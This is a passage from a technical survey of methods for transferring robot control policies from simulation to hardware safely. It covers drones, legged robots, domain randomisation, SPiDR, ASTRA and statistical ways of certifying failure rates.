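Rabiei and colleagues trained one policy on the four-dimensional model and ran it on the six-dimensional drone with a range of inner-loop gains. They set the gains by choosing a natural frequency from 2 to 12 rad/s, which determines how quickly the drone responds to a pitch command, and a damping ratio from 0.2 to 1.0, which determines how much it overshoots and swings back. For each pair, they ran the policy from 100 starting conditions, with the drone level and moving at up to 1 m/s in each direction.

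The drone crossed the wall only with gains that gave a frequency of at most 5 rad/s and a damping ratio of at most 0.6. The average pitch error was also highest at low frequency and damping. If a single pair of gains produces no crossings in 100 runs, we can be 95% confident that its probability of a crossing is below about 3%.

These results support the general idea that better tracking makes transfer safer. But Rabiei and colleagues don't report values of L, α, β or D, so nobody can compare the failure rates with the theorem's bound. They also point out that the policy and the inner loop influence each other, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of changes in the reference.

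More seriously, the theorem doesn't seem to apply to the simulated drone. The drone's published equations contain no noise, so each state and pitch lead to exactly one next state. Two pitches that differ by a thousandth of a degree lead to two different next states, each with probability 1. The total variation distance between the two next-state distributions is therefore 1, the largest possible value. L would have to be at least 1 divided by the difference in pitch, and that difference can be as small as we like, so no finite L works.

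Adding noise makes L finite, but realistic noise may still leave it too large. Near hover, a pitch error of x radians changes the drone's horizontal velocity by about 9.81 × 0.05 × x, or 0.49x m/s, in one time step. If gusts add normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to that velocity, L is about 0.2/s. Getting L = 0.5 would require s to be about 0.4 m/s for each 0.05-second step, which means extremely rough air. With a more modest s of 0.01 m/s, L is about 20. Even with D = 0.5, the theorem would then subtract 4.9 from the guarantee.

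The bound is therefore weakest for a drone in still air, which should be the easiest to predict. Total variation distance treats a drone 1 mm from its predicted position as completely different from the prediction, unless noise could have caused the difference. But a 1 mm error can cause a collision only if the drone is within 1 mm of a wall. For a machine with little noise, it makes more sense to measure how far the full machine strays from the small model and move the wall that much closer in the model. The conformal method of Qin and colleagues can supply this distance, along with a probability that the machine stays within it.

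### Legged robots

The cascade assumption suits a drone because its position and velocity hardly affect how it turns, at least in calm air away from the ground. Esteban, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Control Perspective on Legged Locomotion*, write the equations of a legged robot in a similar form, separating the joints, which the motors control directly, from the body's overall motion. But in their equations, the body's motion affects both the joints' acceleration and the sudden change in joint speeds when a foot hits the ground. When a robot stumbles forward, it lands harder, and the impact disturbs its joints, making recovery more difficult.

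The five steps above don't use the one-way connection directly, but it lets an engineer measure α and β on the inner loop alone. On a legged robot, both can depend on what the whole body is doing, and each footfall can add a tracking error unrelated to any change in the reference. Suppose each of 20 footfalls in a run adds an error of 0.02, for a total of 0.4. With α = 0.8 and L = 0.5, these errors alone subtract 0.5 × 0.4/0.2 = 1 from the guarantee, which leaves nothing.

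Esteban and colleagues instead build the connection between the models into the controller, which sets the joints according to the body's motion so that the robot behaves like a simple inverted pendulum. They prove that if the pendulum has a stable gait, the full robot stays close to a stable gait too, with an error that depends on the mismatch between the models. The proof assumes the motors can deliver any torque, and they demonstrated the controller on a simulated five-link biped moving in a vertical plane. The proof covers stable walking, so avoiding obstacles would need a separate argument.

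Hardware experiments from 2026 show where small models of legged robots work and where they leave out too much. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a Unitree Go2 quadruped walked between waypoints while a small drone kept turning towards it. The safety filters used a unicycle model of the quadruped. With a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the robot collided with the drone when the drone turned into its path, but it avoided the collision with the study's own filter. The training model assumed the drone would keep a constant heading and speed, so the collision probably had more to do with that assumption than with leaving the legs out of the model.

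Shirwatkar and colleagues tested a harder case for the unicycle model, in which a Go2 had to cross a floor cluttered with objects such as phones and cables without stepping on them. The model doesn't represent feet, so a filter that uses it can only steer the whole body around an object. In simulation, two filters that used this model led to far fewer unsafe plans than using no filter. But the robot touched obstacles more often with them than with a third filter, which simulated the whole robot and adjusted where its feet would land.

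The whole-body filter still left about 30 time steps of contact per episode, mostly because of swinging legs and extra steps that the filter hadn't planned. More computation made this worse. In one version, doubling the search rounds from three to six increased the planning time from 0.26 to 0.64 seconds and the time steps in contact from 29 to 46, because the robot had moved on before the plan was ready. All runs on the physical robot succeeded, but an external computer did the planning and the obstacles' positions were known in advance. The method has no safety guarantee.

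A unicycle model is even less able to describe jumping. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a filter for a Go2 with 36 state variables changed a walking policy's actions so that the robot jumped a 25 cm gap. The filter's safety margin combined the trunk's height above the ground, the body's tilt, and contact forces on parts other than the feet. The robot rarely crossed the gap with a filter designed only to avoid failure. When the filter was designed only to reach the far side, the robot often got there but could fall on landing. The new filter succeeded significantly more often than either over 1,000 simulated episodes, and the physical robot also crossed the gap and landed safely.

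Engineers often choose between a kinematic model of a humanoid, which describes only how the joints move, and a dynamic one, which includes forces and inertia. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) compared safety filters based on each during a fast karate chop. In simulation, where the dynamic model was exact, the dynamic filter by itself kept the robot safe with the least interference. On the physical robot, errors in the modeled friction and inertia could make that filter fail, while the kinematic filter could fail because it ignored inertia and tracking error. Using both filters worked better than using either alone.

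In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) put a kinematic filter in front of a controller that accounts for forces and foot contact. They treat the difference between commanded and actual motion as a bounded disturbance, much as Molnar and Ames do, and report that the filter enforced its limits on a real humanoid during walking, remote control and balancing on one leg. The guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within its bound. Lee and colleagues choose cautious settings to allow for the disturbance, but an engineer can't use those settings to predict how large it will be when the robot carries a load or steps on something soft.

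For a robot that walks on a flat floor and only has to avoid large obstacles, a unicycle model can still be a good choice. The model leaves out whether the robot stays upright and whether its body stays within a margin around its planned position, so the engineer needs separate evidence for both. If the robot falls in at most 0.5% of runs and leaves the margin in at most 1%, and the planned path always avoids the obstacles enlarged by that margin, at least 98.5% of runs have neither a fall nor a collision. The engineer can measure both rates in an empty hall, as long as the floor, load and commands resemble those in actual use.

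## Training in simulation for a machine that differs from it

Action filters and tracking bounds limit the harm a bad policy can do, but a policy that needs constant correction isn't much use. It is better to train a policy that behaves safely on the machine without it. This is hard because a simulator's small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the total cost of a run.

### How much a small error can cost

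Tangri and Calliess bound the difference between a policy's expected discounted cost on the machine and in the simulator:

|machine's cost − simulator's cost| ≤ c_max/(1 − γ) × (ε₀ + γ·ε_T/(1 − γ))

- c_max is the largest possible cost of one step and γ is the discount, so c_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total.
- ε₀ is the total variation distance between the starting states in the simulator and on the machine.
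- ε_T is the total variation distance between their next states, given the same state and action. It is an average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with early steps counting for more.
- γ/(1 − γ) adds up the effect of these errors over all steps.

The reasoning resembles the side-by-side argument for the cascaded drone. The simulator and the machine start in different states with probability ε₀, and after that they separate with average probability ε_T per step. Once separated, one may incur the maximum cost at every step while the other incurs none.

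With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible total discounted cost is 100. If the starting states match, a one-step error of 0.001 allows a difference of up to 9.9 between the simulated and real costs. An error of 0.01 allows a difference of up to 99, so we can infer almost nothing about the real cost from the simulated one. An error of 0.01 in the starting states alone would allow a difference of only 1.

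Real systems can come close to this bound. Suppose a robot falls over with probability 0.001 at each step, stays down, and incurs a cost of 1 per step from then on, while the simulated robot never falls. The simulated cost is 0 and the real cost is about 9.0. If the probability of falling is 0.01 per step, the real cost is about 50, roughly half the bound.

One remedy is to train with a stricter cost limit than the machine has to meet. If the machine's limit is 10 and ε_T is 0.001, the simulated cost has to be at most 0.1. If ε_T is 0.0011, no limit is strict enough, because a policy with zero simulated cost could still incur a cost of 10.9 on the machine. A smaller γ reduces the bound but also gives late violations less weight in the cost.

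Total variation distance is also a harsh measure for machines with little noise, as it was for the drone. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far the simulator's next states would have to move to match the machine's. Their version of the bound is

machine's cost ≤ simulator's cost + γ·L/(1 − γ) × average Wasserstein distance,

where L limits how much the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. If moving the robot by a metre changes that cost by at most 5, an average error of 1 mm per step adds only about 0.5. But if there is a place where 1 cm decides between a cost of 0 and a cost of 100, L is at least 10,000 per metre, and the same error allows a difference of 990.

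As and colleagues tried training with stricter cost limits for a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive to a goal past obstacles. Limits of 7.5 and 0 reduced the car's real cost, but not enough to meet the original limit. The training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit of 0. A stricter limit also requires the same caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

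ε_T is an average over the states that the policy visits, so an engineer can also reduce the gap by training the policy to avoid states where the simulator is wrong, or by correcting the simulator in those states.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many simulators, each with its own randomly chosen properties. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues varied the appearance of simulated scenes so that a vision network would also work on real images. In 2018, Peng and colleagues did the same with physical properties such as mass and friction. The method is now standard because it is easy to add to existing training and needs no recordings from the machine.

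In a constrained problem, domain randomisation usually limits the average cost over all the simulators. Suppose a policy has a cost of 5 in each of nine simulators and 70 in the tenth. The average is 11.5, which meets a limit of 12. If the real machine resembles the tenth simulator, perhaps because its floor is slippery, the policy's cost will be nearly six times the limit.

The policy can also fail when every simulator is close to the machine. As and colleagues construct an example with a single decision, which leads either to a state with a reward and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state with neither. With γ = 0.99 and a one-step error of at most 0.1, the numbers are:

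| Action | Chance of the costly state, every simulator | Chance on the machine | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 49.5 | 59.4 |

If the limit is 59.4, training selects action A, which earns more reward than action B and meets the limit in every simulator, but only B meets it on the machine. Averaging over simulators doesn't help because they all have the same error.

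Randomising a simulator's parameters over a wider range doesn't necessarily help a policy transfer safely. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a simple model of its motion and tested it in a more detailed simulator that included tyre forces and motor dynamics. They widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the car still exceeded its cost limit. The simple model has no tyre forces, so it can't skid at any throttle setting, and probably no throttle range could have made it behave like the detailed car.

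The results on hardware were similar. Policies trained with domain randomisation for the real race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped met their cost limits in simulation but far exceeded them on the physical machines. The quadruped's legs can hit each other, so it incurred a cost of 1 for every time step on which a joint went beyond 75% of its maximum angle in either direction. Its reward, which measured how well it followed commands, was about as high as with a safer method, so the problem would not have been visible from the reward alone.

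### Penalising disagreement between simulators

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever the randomised simulators disagree:

1. Let the policy choose an action in one randomly drawn simulator.
2. Have several other randomly drawn simulators predict the next state from the same state and action.
3. Calculate the variance of their predictions for each state variable, and add up these variances.
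4. Multiply the sum by a weight w and add it to the safety cost of that step.
5. Train the policy as usual with the higher cost.

Suppose four simulators predict a car's sideways speed after one step. On a gentle bend they predict 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 m/s, which gives a variance of 0.00005. Multiplied by the weight w = 45, this adds about 0.002 to the cost. On a sharp bend they predict 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 m/s. The variance is 0.025, which adds 1.1, more than a typical collision cost of 1 per step. The policy learns to slow down before sharp bends and can still drive normally elsewhere.

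In tests by As and colleagues, SPiDR met the cost limits on both real machines, a car and a quadruped. They trained five policies per setting and ran each five times on the car and ten times on the quadruped. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward than plain domain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. On the quadruped, it completed every trial without falling, and it also met the limit with a different training algorithm. This is better evidence than most methods in this field have, but after ten trials without a fall, any one policy's probability of falling could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

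Training with several simulators adds little computation. In three simulated walking tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within its limit, and even 32 slowed training only slightly.

The safety theorem assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's true error, which nobody can calculate without data from the machine. As and colleagues show that disagreement among simulators can replace the true error if the machine behaves much like the average of the simulators and the simulators' predictions always vary by some minimum amount. Even then, their bound includes a term for the remaining mismatch, and this term doesn't shrink when the simulators agree.

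The example with actions A and B shows why agreement among the simulators is not enough. The variance of the next state is 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B, so the penalty is slightly larger for B, the safe action. Because all the simulators are identical, the penalty comes entirely from chance. A large enough weight on the penalty would still rule out A, but only by making the limit stricter for both actions.

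The weight also has to suit the task. As and colleagues used 45 on the race car, while 0.6 was enough for a simulated cart balancing a pole. The weights differ partly because variance depends on units. Measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000. As and colleagues suggest starting with a weight that makes the penalty about as large as the safety cost, running the policy on the machine, and reducing the weight until the measured cost is just within the limit. The first run is safe only if the initial weight is high enough.

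If the weight is too high, the policy loses useful behavior. In the cart's swing-up task, the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright, which is where the policy has to bring it. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) reports that in simulated tests, a robot trained with SPiDR sometimes stopped completely to avoid costs.

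### Training for the worst case

Robust constrained training replaces the average over simulators with the worst case in a set of simulators, called the uncertainty set. It looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that meet the cost limit in every simulator in the set. In the example with ten simulators, it would reject the policy because its cost is 70 in one of them.

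If the machine is in the uncertainty set and training succeeds, the policy meets the cost limit on the machine. Training is difficult because the algorithm must search for the worst simulator while the policy is still changing. The worst simulator for the reward may also differ from the worst for the cost. For a delivery robot, a heavy load might be worst for speed and a slippery floor worst for collisions. If the set contains both extremes, there may be no useful policy that meets the limit.

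Practical methods therefore approximate the worst case. RAMU (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) trains in a single simulator and gives more weight to bad outcomes when it estimates future rewards and costs. On the real Go1, it followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The test was harsh because As and colleagues used RAMU's default settings and didn't combine it with domain randomisation. They think training in a single simulator was the main reason for the falls. In several of their simulated tasks, RAMU did about as well as SPiDR.

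### An intermediate stage between simulator and machine

In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) trained a robot to navigate indoor spaces using its camera. They added a "Lab" stage between the first simulator and the real world. This stage is more realistic than the first simulator and places more weight on avoiding collisions. As and colleagues describe it as a high-fidelity simulator, so it need not be a physical laboratory.

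The method trains a performance policy to reach the target and a backup policy to avoid collisions. The backup policy uses a learned version of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, in which the safety value of a state is the worst danger the robot will meet from there if it acts as safely as possible. The robot can't change its current danger, so this value is the larger of the current danger and the lowest safety value it can reach at the next step. Learning the value with a neural network avoids the grid that takes so much computation, but loses the exact calculation's guarantee.

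If the performance policy proposes an action whose safety value is above a threshold, the backup policy takes over. This action filter makes exploration in the Lab stage safer. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the policy also learns several ways to do the task, such as different paths to the target. In the Lab stage, it learns which ways work best in the new surroundings.

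A statistical method called PAC-Bayes then uses the Lab results to calculate a lower bound on the average success rate in new environments. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* reports bounds of 70% to 90%. They apply to environments drawn from the same distribution as those in the Lab stage, so they cover real rooms only if those rooms resemble the Lab's. Hsu and colleagues also tested a quadruped in 10 real indoor spaces. Even ten successes in ten such spaces would show, with 95% confidence, only that the robot succeeds in at least 74% of similar spaces.

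### Adapting to the machine during use

The methods described so far produce a policy that takes the same action in a given state for every version of the machine. This forces a compromise when different versions need different actions. For example, a car 30 m from a junction can keep its speed on a dry road but should already be braking on ice.

Han and Feng let the policy identify the version it is running on. An encoder reads recent transitions, including their rewards and costs, and summarises them in a few numbers called a latent variable. The policy receives this variable along with the current state. If the real environment lies within the randomised range, and the policy meets its limit d there when the latent variable is correct, then:

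real cost ≤ d + L_c · ε(N)

ε(N) is the average error of the latent variable after N real transitions, and L_c bounds how much a given error can add to the cost. This added cost disappears as the estimate improves. To compensate for it at the start, the policy selects actions based on the higher-cost predicted outcomes, then gradually returns to using the average.

The theorem's guarantee that a suitable degree of caution exists holds only after a minimum number of real transitions, so it doesn't cover the first moments of use, when the policy is based on the least information about the machine. The method also uses simulations to calculate how much caution each value of N requires. If the simulator underestimates the error, the policy won't be cautious enough.

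Policies were trained in 2,048 simulated environments and tested in 64 new ones, some deliberately unlike the training environments. The robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and the car had to follow traffic smoothly. The table shows average rewards and costs in the new environments.

| Training method | Robot: reward | Robot: cost (limit 10) | Car: reward | Car: cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
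| One simulator | 91 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 83 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| SPiDR | 43 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Robust training | 13 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |
| Latent variable | 50 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |

All five methods had kept the robot's cost within its limit during training, but only the latent-variable method still did so in the new environments. It also earned more reward than SPiDR on both tasks. Without the initial caution, the robot's cost exceeded the limit at first and fell as the encoder collected data.

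The poor results of robust training are little evidence about worst-case methods in general, because the version in this comparison defended against corrupted observations instead of changed physics. Han and Feng ran no tests on a physical machine. They also assume that the environment stays the same during use, so if a road suddenly turned icy, the policy would be relying on old data.

### Correcting the simulator with recordings

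None of these methods changes the simulator's equations. ASTRA, the history-based method of Deng and colleagues mentioned earlier, uses recordings from the robot to correct a simulator that leaves out most of the robot's state. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run some policy on the robot and record its states, actions and rewards.
2. For each recorded step, put the simulator into the matching abstract state, give it the same action, and record its prediction. Each real transition now has a simulated partner.
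3. Train a recurrent network, the history encoder, to summarise the abstract states and actions so far. A second part of the network uses this summary to correct the simulator's prediction.
4. Train another encoder that produces matching summaries from the robot's own full history, for use on the real robot.
5. Train the policy in the corrected simulator. At each step the policy reads the current summary and picks an action, the simulator predicts the next state, and the network corrects it before the run continues.

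In step 3, training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- the squared difference between the corrected next state and the robot's actual next abstract state
- the squared difference between the predicted and recorded rewards
- a loss that is large when the network, given the current summary and action, considers the next summary unlikely

The first loss makes the simulator more accurate. The other two make the summary keep information that matters for the task and for later steps, even if that information hardly affects the next position.

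Deng and colleagues first tested ASTRA between simulators. The simple one treated a four-legged robot as a moving point, while the target fully simulated its body and joints in a maze. They recorded 200 runs of about 500 steps with a random policy. ASTRA had the highest success rate of the transfer methods in both mazes. In the longer maze, it succeeded in 40% of runs, compared with 27% for neural-augmented simulation (NAS), an earlier method that also uses history but trains only on the first loss. ASTRA's success rate fell to 29% without the reward loss and to 35% without the loss on the next summary. In the shorter maze, when the robot's legs were 25% longer than in the recordings, ASTRA succeeded in 65% of runs, compared with 21% for a policy from the uncorrected simulator.

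Tests on a simulated humanoid found that keeping the right variables in the model can help as much as a better training method. When the most abstract model treated the upper body as one rigid piece, policies that relied on domain randomisation ended their runs within 63 steps. ASTRA kept the humanoid balanced for longest, but not for as long as a policy trained directly on the full humanoid. Every method did better with a model that included all the joints. Adding the centre of mass and the body's velocity brought smaller gains, and NAS and the best randomisation method then came close to the directly trained policy.

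The tasks on the physical NAO were to walk through a maze without touching the walls and to kick a ball into a goal within 30 seconds. Each result is an average over three training runs with 20 trials each.

| Method | Maze | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected simulator | 27% | 7% |
| Random noise on actions | 33% | 12% |
| COMPASS, a more elaborate randomisation method | 50% | 40% |
| RMA, which infers physical parameters from history | 51% | 10% |
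| Learning from the recordings alone | 17% | 5% |
| Uncorrected simulator, then fine-tuning on recordings | 31% | 8% |
| NAS | 53% | 37% |
| ASTRA | 73% | 56% |

ASTRA's lead is large enough to be convincing, and its three training runs gave similar results. Deng and colleagues attribute the maze result to ASTRA's more cautious route. Policies from the uncorrected simulator cut corners, walking 10.9 m on successful runs compared with 12.3 m for ASTRA. But NAS and COMPASS walked slightly further than ASTRA and still failed more often, so caution can't be the whole explanation.

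ASTRA makes no safety claim, and its robot fails more than one maze run in four, which is too often to call it safe. ASTRA has no cost limit, and its losses don't include a safety cost. An engineer could train the network to predict the cost alongside the reward, but this would work badly for rare events. If none of the recorded runs includes a fall, the network may learn to always predict zero cost.

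The corrections are also unreliable in situations that the recordings don't cover. Deng and colleagues recorded only 50 runs for the NAO's maze and turned them into 200 by rotating and shifting them. That is reasonable on a uniform floor, but it would teach the network that a slope or the edge of a carpet has the same effect everywhere. Training will tend to exploit wrong corrections, much as the controller search exploited the missing delays in Liu and colleagues' model of their arm.

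More recordings of the same kind bring diminishing returns. In the longer maze, going from 150 to 300 runs improved the success rate by less than 10%. Recordings of the new policy would be more informative, but someone first has to decide whether that policy is safe enough to run.

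## Deciding whether a trained policy may run on the machine

Someone still has to decide whether a policy trained carefully in simulation may run on the machine. The evidence can come from trials of the policy, from a simulator whose error has been measured on the machine, or from records of a safe policy already in use.

| Evidence | What runs on the machine beforehand | What the evidence can certify | Main assumption |
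|---|---|---|---|
| Direct trials | The new policy | A limit on the failure probability | Later runs resemble the trials |
| Simulator widened by the measured gap | Random commands, to measure the gap | A limit on the failure probability in the widened simulator | The new policy meets the same kinds of error as the random commands did |
| Records of a safe policy | The old policy only | A limit on the expected cost | The two policies act alike, and conditions stay the same |

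### Direct trials

If a policy fails in a fraction ε of runs, N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^N. After N runs without a failure, we can therefore be 1 − (1 − ε)^N confident that the failure probability is below ε. For 95% confidence, it takes 299 runs without a failure to establish a limit of 1%, and 2,995 to establish a limit of 0.1%. At one minute per run, including the reset, these tests take about 5 hours and 50 hours respectively.

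A policy can fail a run and still pass the test, but only if the engineer chose a plan that allows failures before the first run. For the 1% limit, a plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs, and a plan that allows two needs 628.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that evaluations of robot manipulation are often limited to 10 to 60 trials and often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. Even if all 60 trials succeed, the failure probability could be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence.

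Ordinary statistics can also mislead when failures are rare. The usual t-test estimates uncertainty from the spread of the results. Two runs without a failure have no spread, so the test would put the failure probability at exactly zero. Chen and Weng (2026) give a less extreme example in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*. A task with a true success rate of 55% produced, by chance, only one success in eight trials, and some standard intervals missed the true rate.

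A more common mistake is to repeat the test until the policy passes. Suppose a policy fails in exactly 1% of runs, and the engineer restarts the count after every failure, blaming a loose cable or a bad battery. The policy will eventually reach 299 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average. Retraining between attempts doesn't solve the problem. If ten successive policies each fail in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one passes a 299-run test is 40%.

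The trials also expose the machine to a policy that nobody has cleared yet. If the policy fails in 10% of runs, the first failure will probably come within the first seven. The engineer can reduce the harm by replacing the wall with a line on the floor, or by keeping an action filter on, in which case the result applies to the policy and filter together.

### Adding simulated runs to a few real ones

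Several recent methods use simulated runs to learn more from a small number of real trials, while keeping a statistical bound on the real result.

SureSim, the method of Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, runs some test cases both on the robot and in simulation. The differences within these pairs correct the average of many more simulated runs:

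estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose the robot scores 0.80 on average over 60 objects, and the simulator scores 0.70 on the same 60. If the simulator then averages 0.72 over 1,000 more objects, adding the 0.10 difference gives an estimate of 0.82 for the robot. A simulator that always scores 0.10 too low therefore doesn't distort the estimate. The method's precision depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies from one object to the next. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, the difference varies less than the real score only when their correlation is above 0.5.

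Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that pick up and place toy kitchen items with a Franka Panda arm. For the first policy, the correlation between simulated and hardware results was 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 more simulated objects, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over 25% of the hardware trials. For the second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the simulations saved over 20%. But when they tested the second policy only from starting positions where it did well, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations saved no hardware trials. This will often happen with a policy that is nearly ready for use, because there are few failures left to predict.

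*Sim2Val* (2025) reports much larger savings for a driving policy, using real driving logs paired with reconstructions of the same drives. At intersections, 138 real samples combined with simulation gave as narrow an interval for the closest distance to another vehicle as 807 real samples alone. Distance is easier to predict than success or failure, and the correlation was above 0.9. However, the method relies on a variance estimate that can be too small when there are few pairs. When Badithela and colleagues tested this type of interval between two simulators, adding simulated runs sometimes made the interval miss the true mean more often.

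Chen and Weng's method, which doesn't need pairs, treats each possible success rate as a claim to bet against and uses a bank of simulators only to choose the stakes. Suppose the claim is that the robot succeeds 50% of the time, while the simulators predict 90%. The formula might then give a stake of 1.6, so each real success multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + 1.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and each failure multiplies it by 1 + 1.6 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the claim is true, the money stays level on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. Six successes in a row multiply the money by about 34, which exceeds 20 and so rules out the claim at 95% confidence. The interval for the success rate contains every claim that the bets haven't ruled out.

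The theorem holds after every trial, so the engineer can check the interval each time and stop at any point. A bad simulator leads to bad bets, which widen the interval but don't invalidate it. In tests on synthetic data and real robots, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those of other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 samples or fewer.

Even a perfect simulator, though, can't reduce the number of trials needed to show that a dangerous failure is rare. In a test to rule out a 1% failure probability, the largest stake that can't put the bettor into debt multiplies the money by 1/0.99 after each run without a failure. Reaching a factor of 20 therefore takes 299 such runs, the same as with direct trials alone. These methods are still good for measuring how well a policy does its job.

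### Widening the simulator by the measured gap

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, use the hardware to measure the simulator's error instead of testing the controller. The simulator then has to cover that error:

1. Drive the robot to a random position and give it a random command.
2. After one step of the simplified model, record the distance between the robot's actual state and the model's prediction.
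3. Repeat this N times and keep the largest distance, Λ.
4. Add a random disturbance of up to Λ to every step of the simulator.
5. Run the controller in many random scenarios in this widened simulator, and reject it if it crashes.

The formula for clean runs applies to both halves. Taking N measurements gives confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N that a new one will be at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε. Completing N simulated runs without a crash gives the same confidence that the next simulated run will avoid a crash with probability at least 1 − ε.

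They tested the method on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots, and on a quadruped, using a unicycle model for both. For the Robotarium, they used 600 measurements to compute an error bound of Λ = 0.198, which covers at least 99.5% of errors with 95% confidence. A larger set of 2,400 measurements was consistent with this bound. For the quadruped, the bound came from 100 measurements and covered 97% of errors. They then tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot until they found one that succeeded in at least 99% of widened simulations, with 95% confidence. Trying so many controllers makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, but they confirmed the result by running the final controllers in 20,000 more scenarios.

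On hardware, the Robotarium controller completed 40 runs without a failure among ten fixed obstacles and three moving robots. The quadruped completed 10 runs among five fixed obstacles. Neither controller needed tuning on the machine. These results are encouraging, but on their own they are still consistent with failure probabilities of 7% for the Robotarium controller and 26% for the quadruped.

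The two guarantees don't combine into a 99% guarantee for the real robot. The gap covers a single step, and the simulated runs lasted up to 200 steps. If each step independently stays within the gap with probability 0.995, only 37% of 200-step runs stay within it throughout, and with probability 0.97, almost none do.

The simulated disturbances are also drawn uniformly and independently, so they tend to cancel out. Suppose each step can add an error of up to 1 cm in either direction along a line, and nothing corrects it. After 200 steps, the simulated robot is typically about 8 cm off. A real robot with one worn wheel might err by 1 cm in the same direction every time and end up 2 m off. A controller that corrects the robot's position will remove much of this error, but the widened simulator hardly tests whether it does. Holding the disturbance at its limit in one direction for whole runs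 would be a better test.

A single number for the gap can also be crude because it combines position and heading errors. The Robotarium's robots move less than 7 mm per step, so most of the 0.198 is presumably heading error, in radians. The widened simulator, as described, also applies the same 0.198 to position, in metres. Measuring the two errors separately would avoid simulating large position errors that the real robot can't make.

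The measurements also have to be independent and cover the commands that the new policy will give. Akella and colleagues chose commands at random over the whole permitted range, which suits a unicycle with two inputs. Random sampling would be much harder for a policy that commands 12 joints directly, since some random commands would make the robot fall.

A measured gap between simulation and hardware applies only to the place where it was measured. In their earlier study of a Unitree A1's walking speed, Akella and colleagues found gaps from 0.105 in the laboratory to 0.127 on a ramp. The smallest simulated margin was 0.014, so an engineer relying on the simulator alone would have expected the robot to pass. Subtracting the laboratory gap lowers the guaranteed margin to −0.091, which means the method could not rule out a failure there. In its worst laboratory test, the robot did miss its requirement,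 with a margin of −0.045, probably because the motors lost power as the battery drained.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, check policies in simulation without first measuring the sim-to-real gap. They train a policy for a small region of starting states, then sample new starting states and disturbances to look for violations. They add any violation to the training set and resume training. If the policy passes, they enlarge the region and repeat.

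The final verified region was 6 times as large as the one a mathematical proof could cover for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. These ratios compare volumes, so if the cart's state has 4 variables and the quadrotor's has 12, both regions are only about 57% wider in each direction. The policies also worked on the physical machines, and those with larger verified regions did better. Region size may therefore be a useful way to choose between policies. But the certificate covers only the starting states and disturbances that the simulator draws, and the simulator may not include the machine's own errors.

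### Using the records of a safe policy

Many machines already have a safe controller, and its daily operation produces records. Importance sampling uses these records to estimate the cost of a new policy that has never run on the machine. It gives more weight to recorded runs that are more likely under the new policy than under the existing controller.

Suppose a robot makes two moves, each fast or slow. The old policy moves fast with probability 0.2, and the new one with probability 0.3. The robot hits something, at a cost of 1, only if both moves are fast. The weight of a run is the new policy's probability of choosing its moves divided by the old policy's:

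| Moves | Probability, old policy | Probability, new policy | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Fast, slow | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Slow, fast | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Slow, slow | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0 |

In 100 runs of the old policy, we expect 4 collisions. Each counts as 2.25 collisions, which makes 9 in total, or 0.09 per run, exactly the new policy's expected cost. If the first move had a cost of its own, that cost would get only the first move's weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, because the second move can't affect what has already happened.

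The machine's own randomness cancels out of the weights, because the chance that a wheel slips after a given move is the same under both policies. The calculation therefore needs no model of the machine. It also doesn't need the Markov property, so it works even if the policy sees only a few of the machine's state variables.

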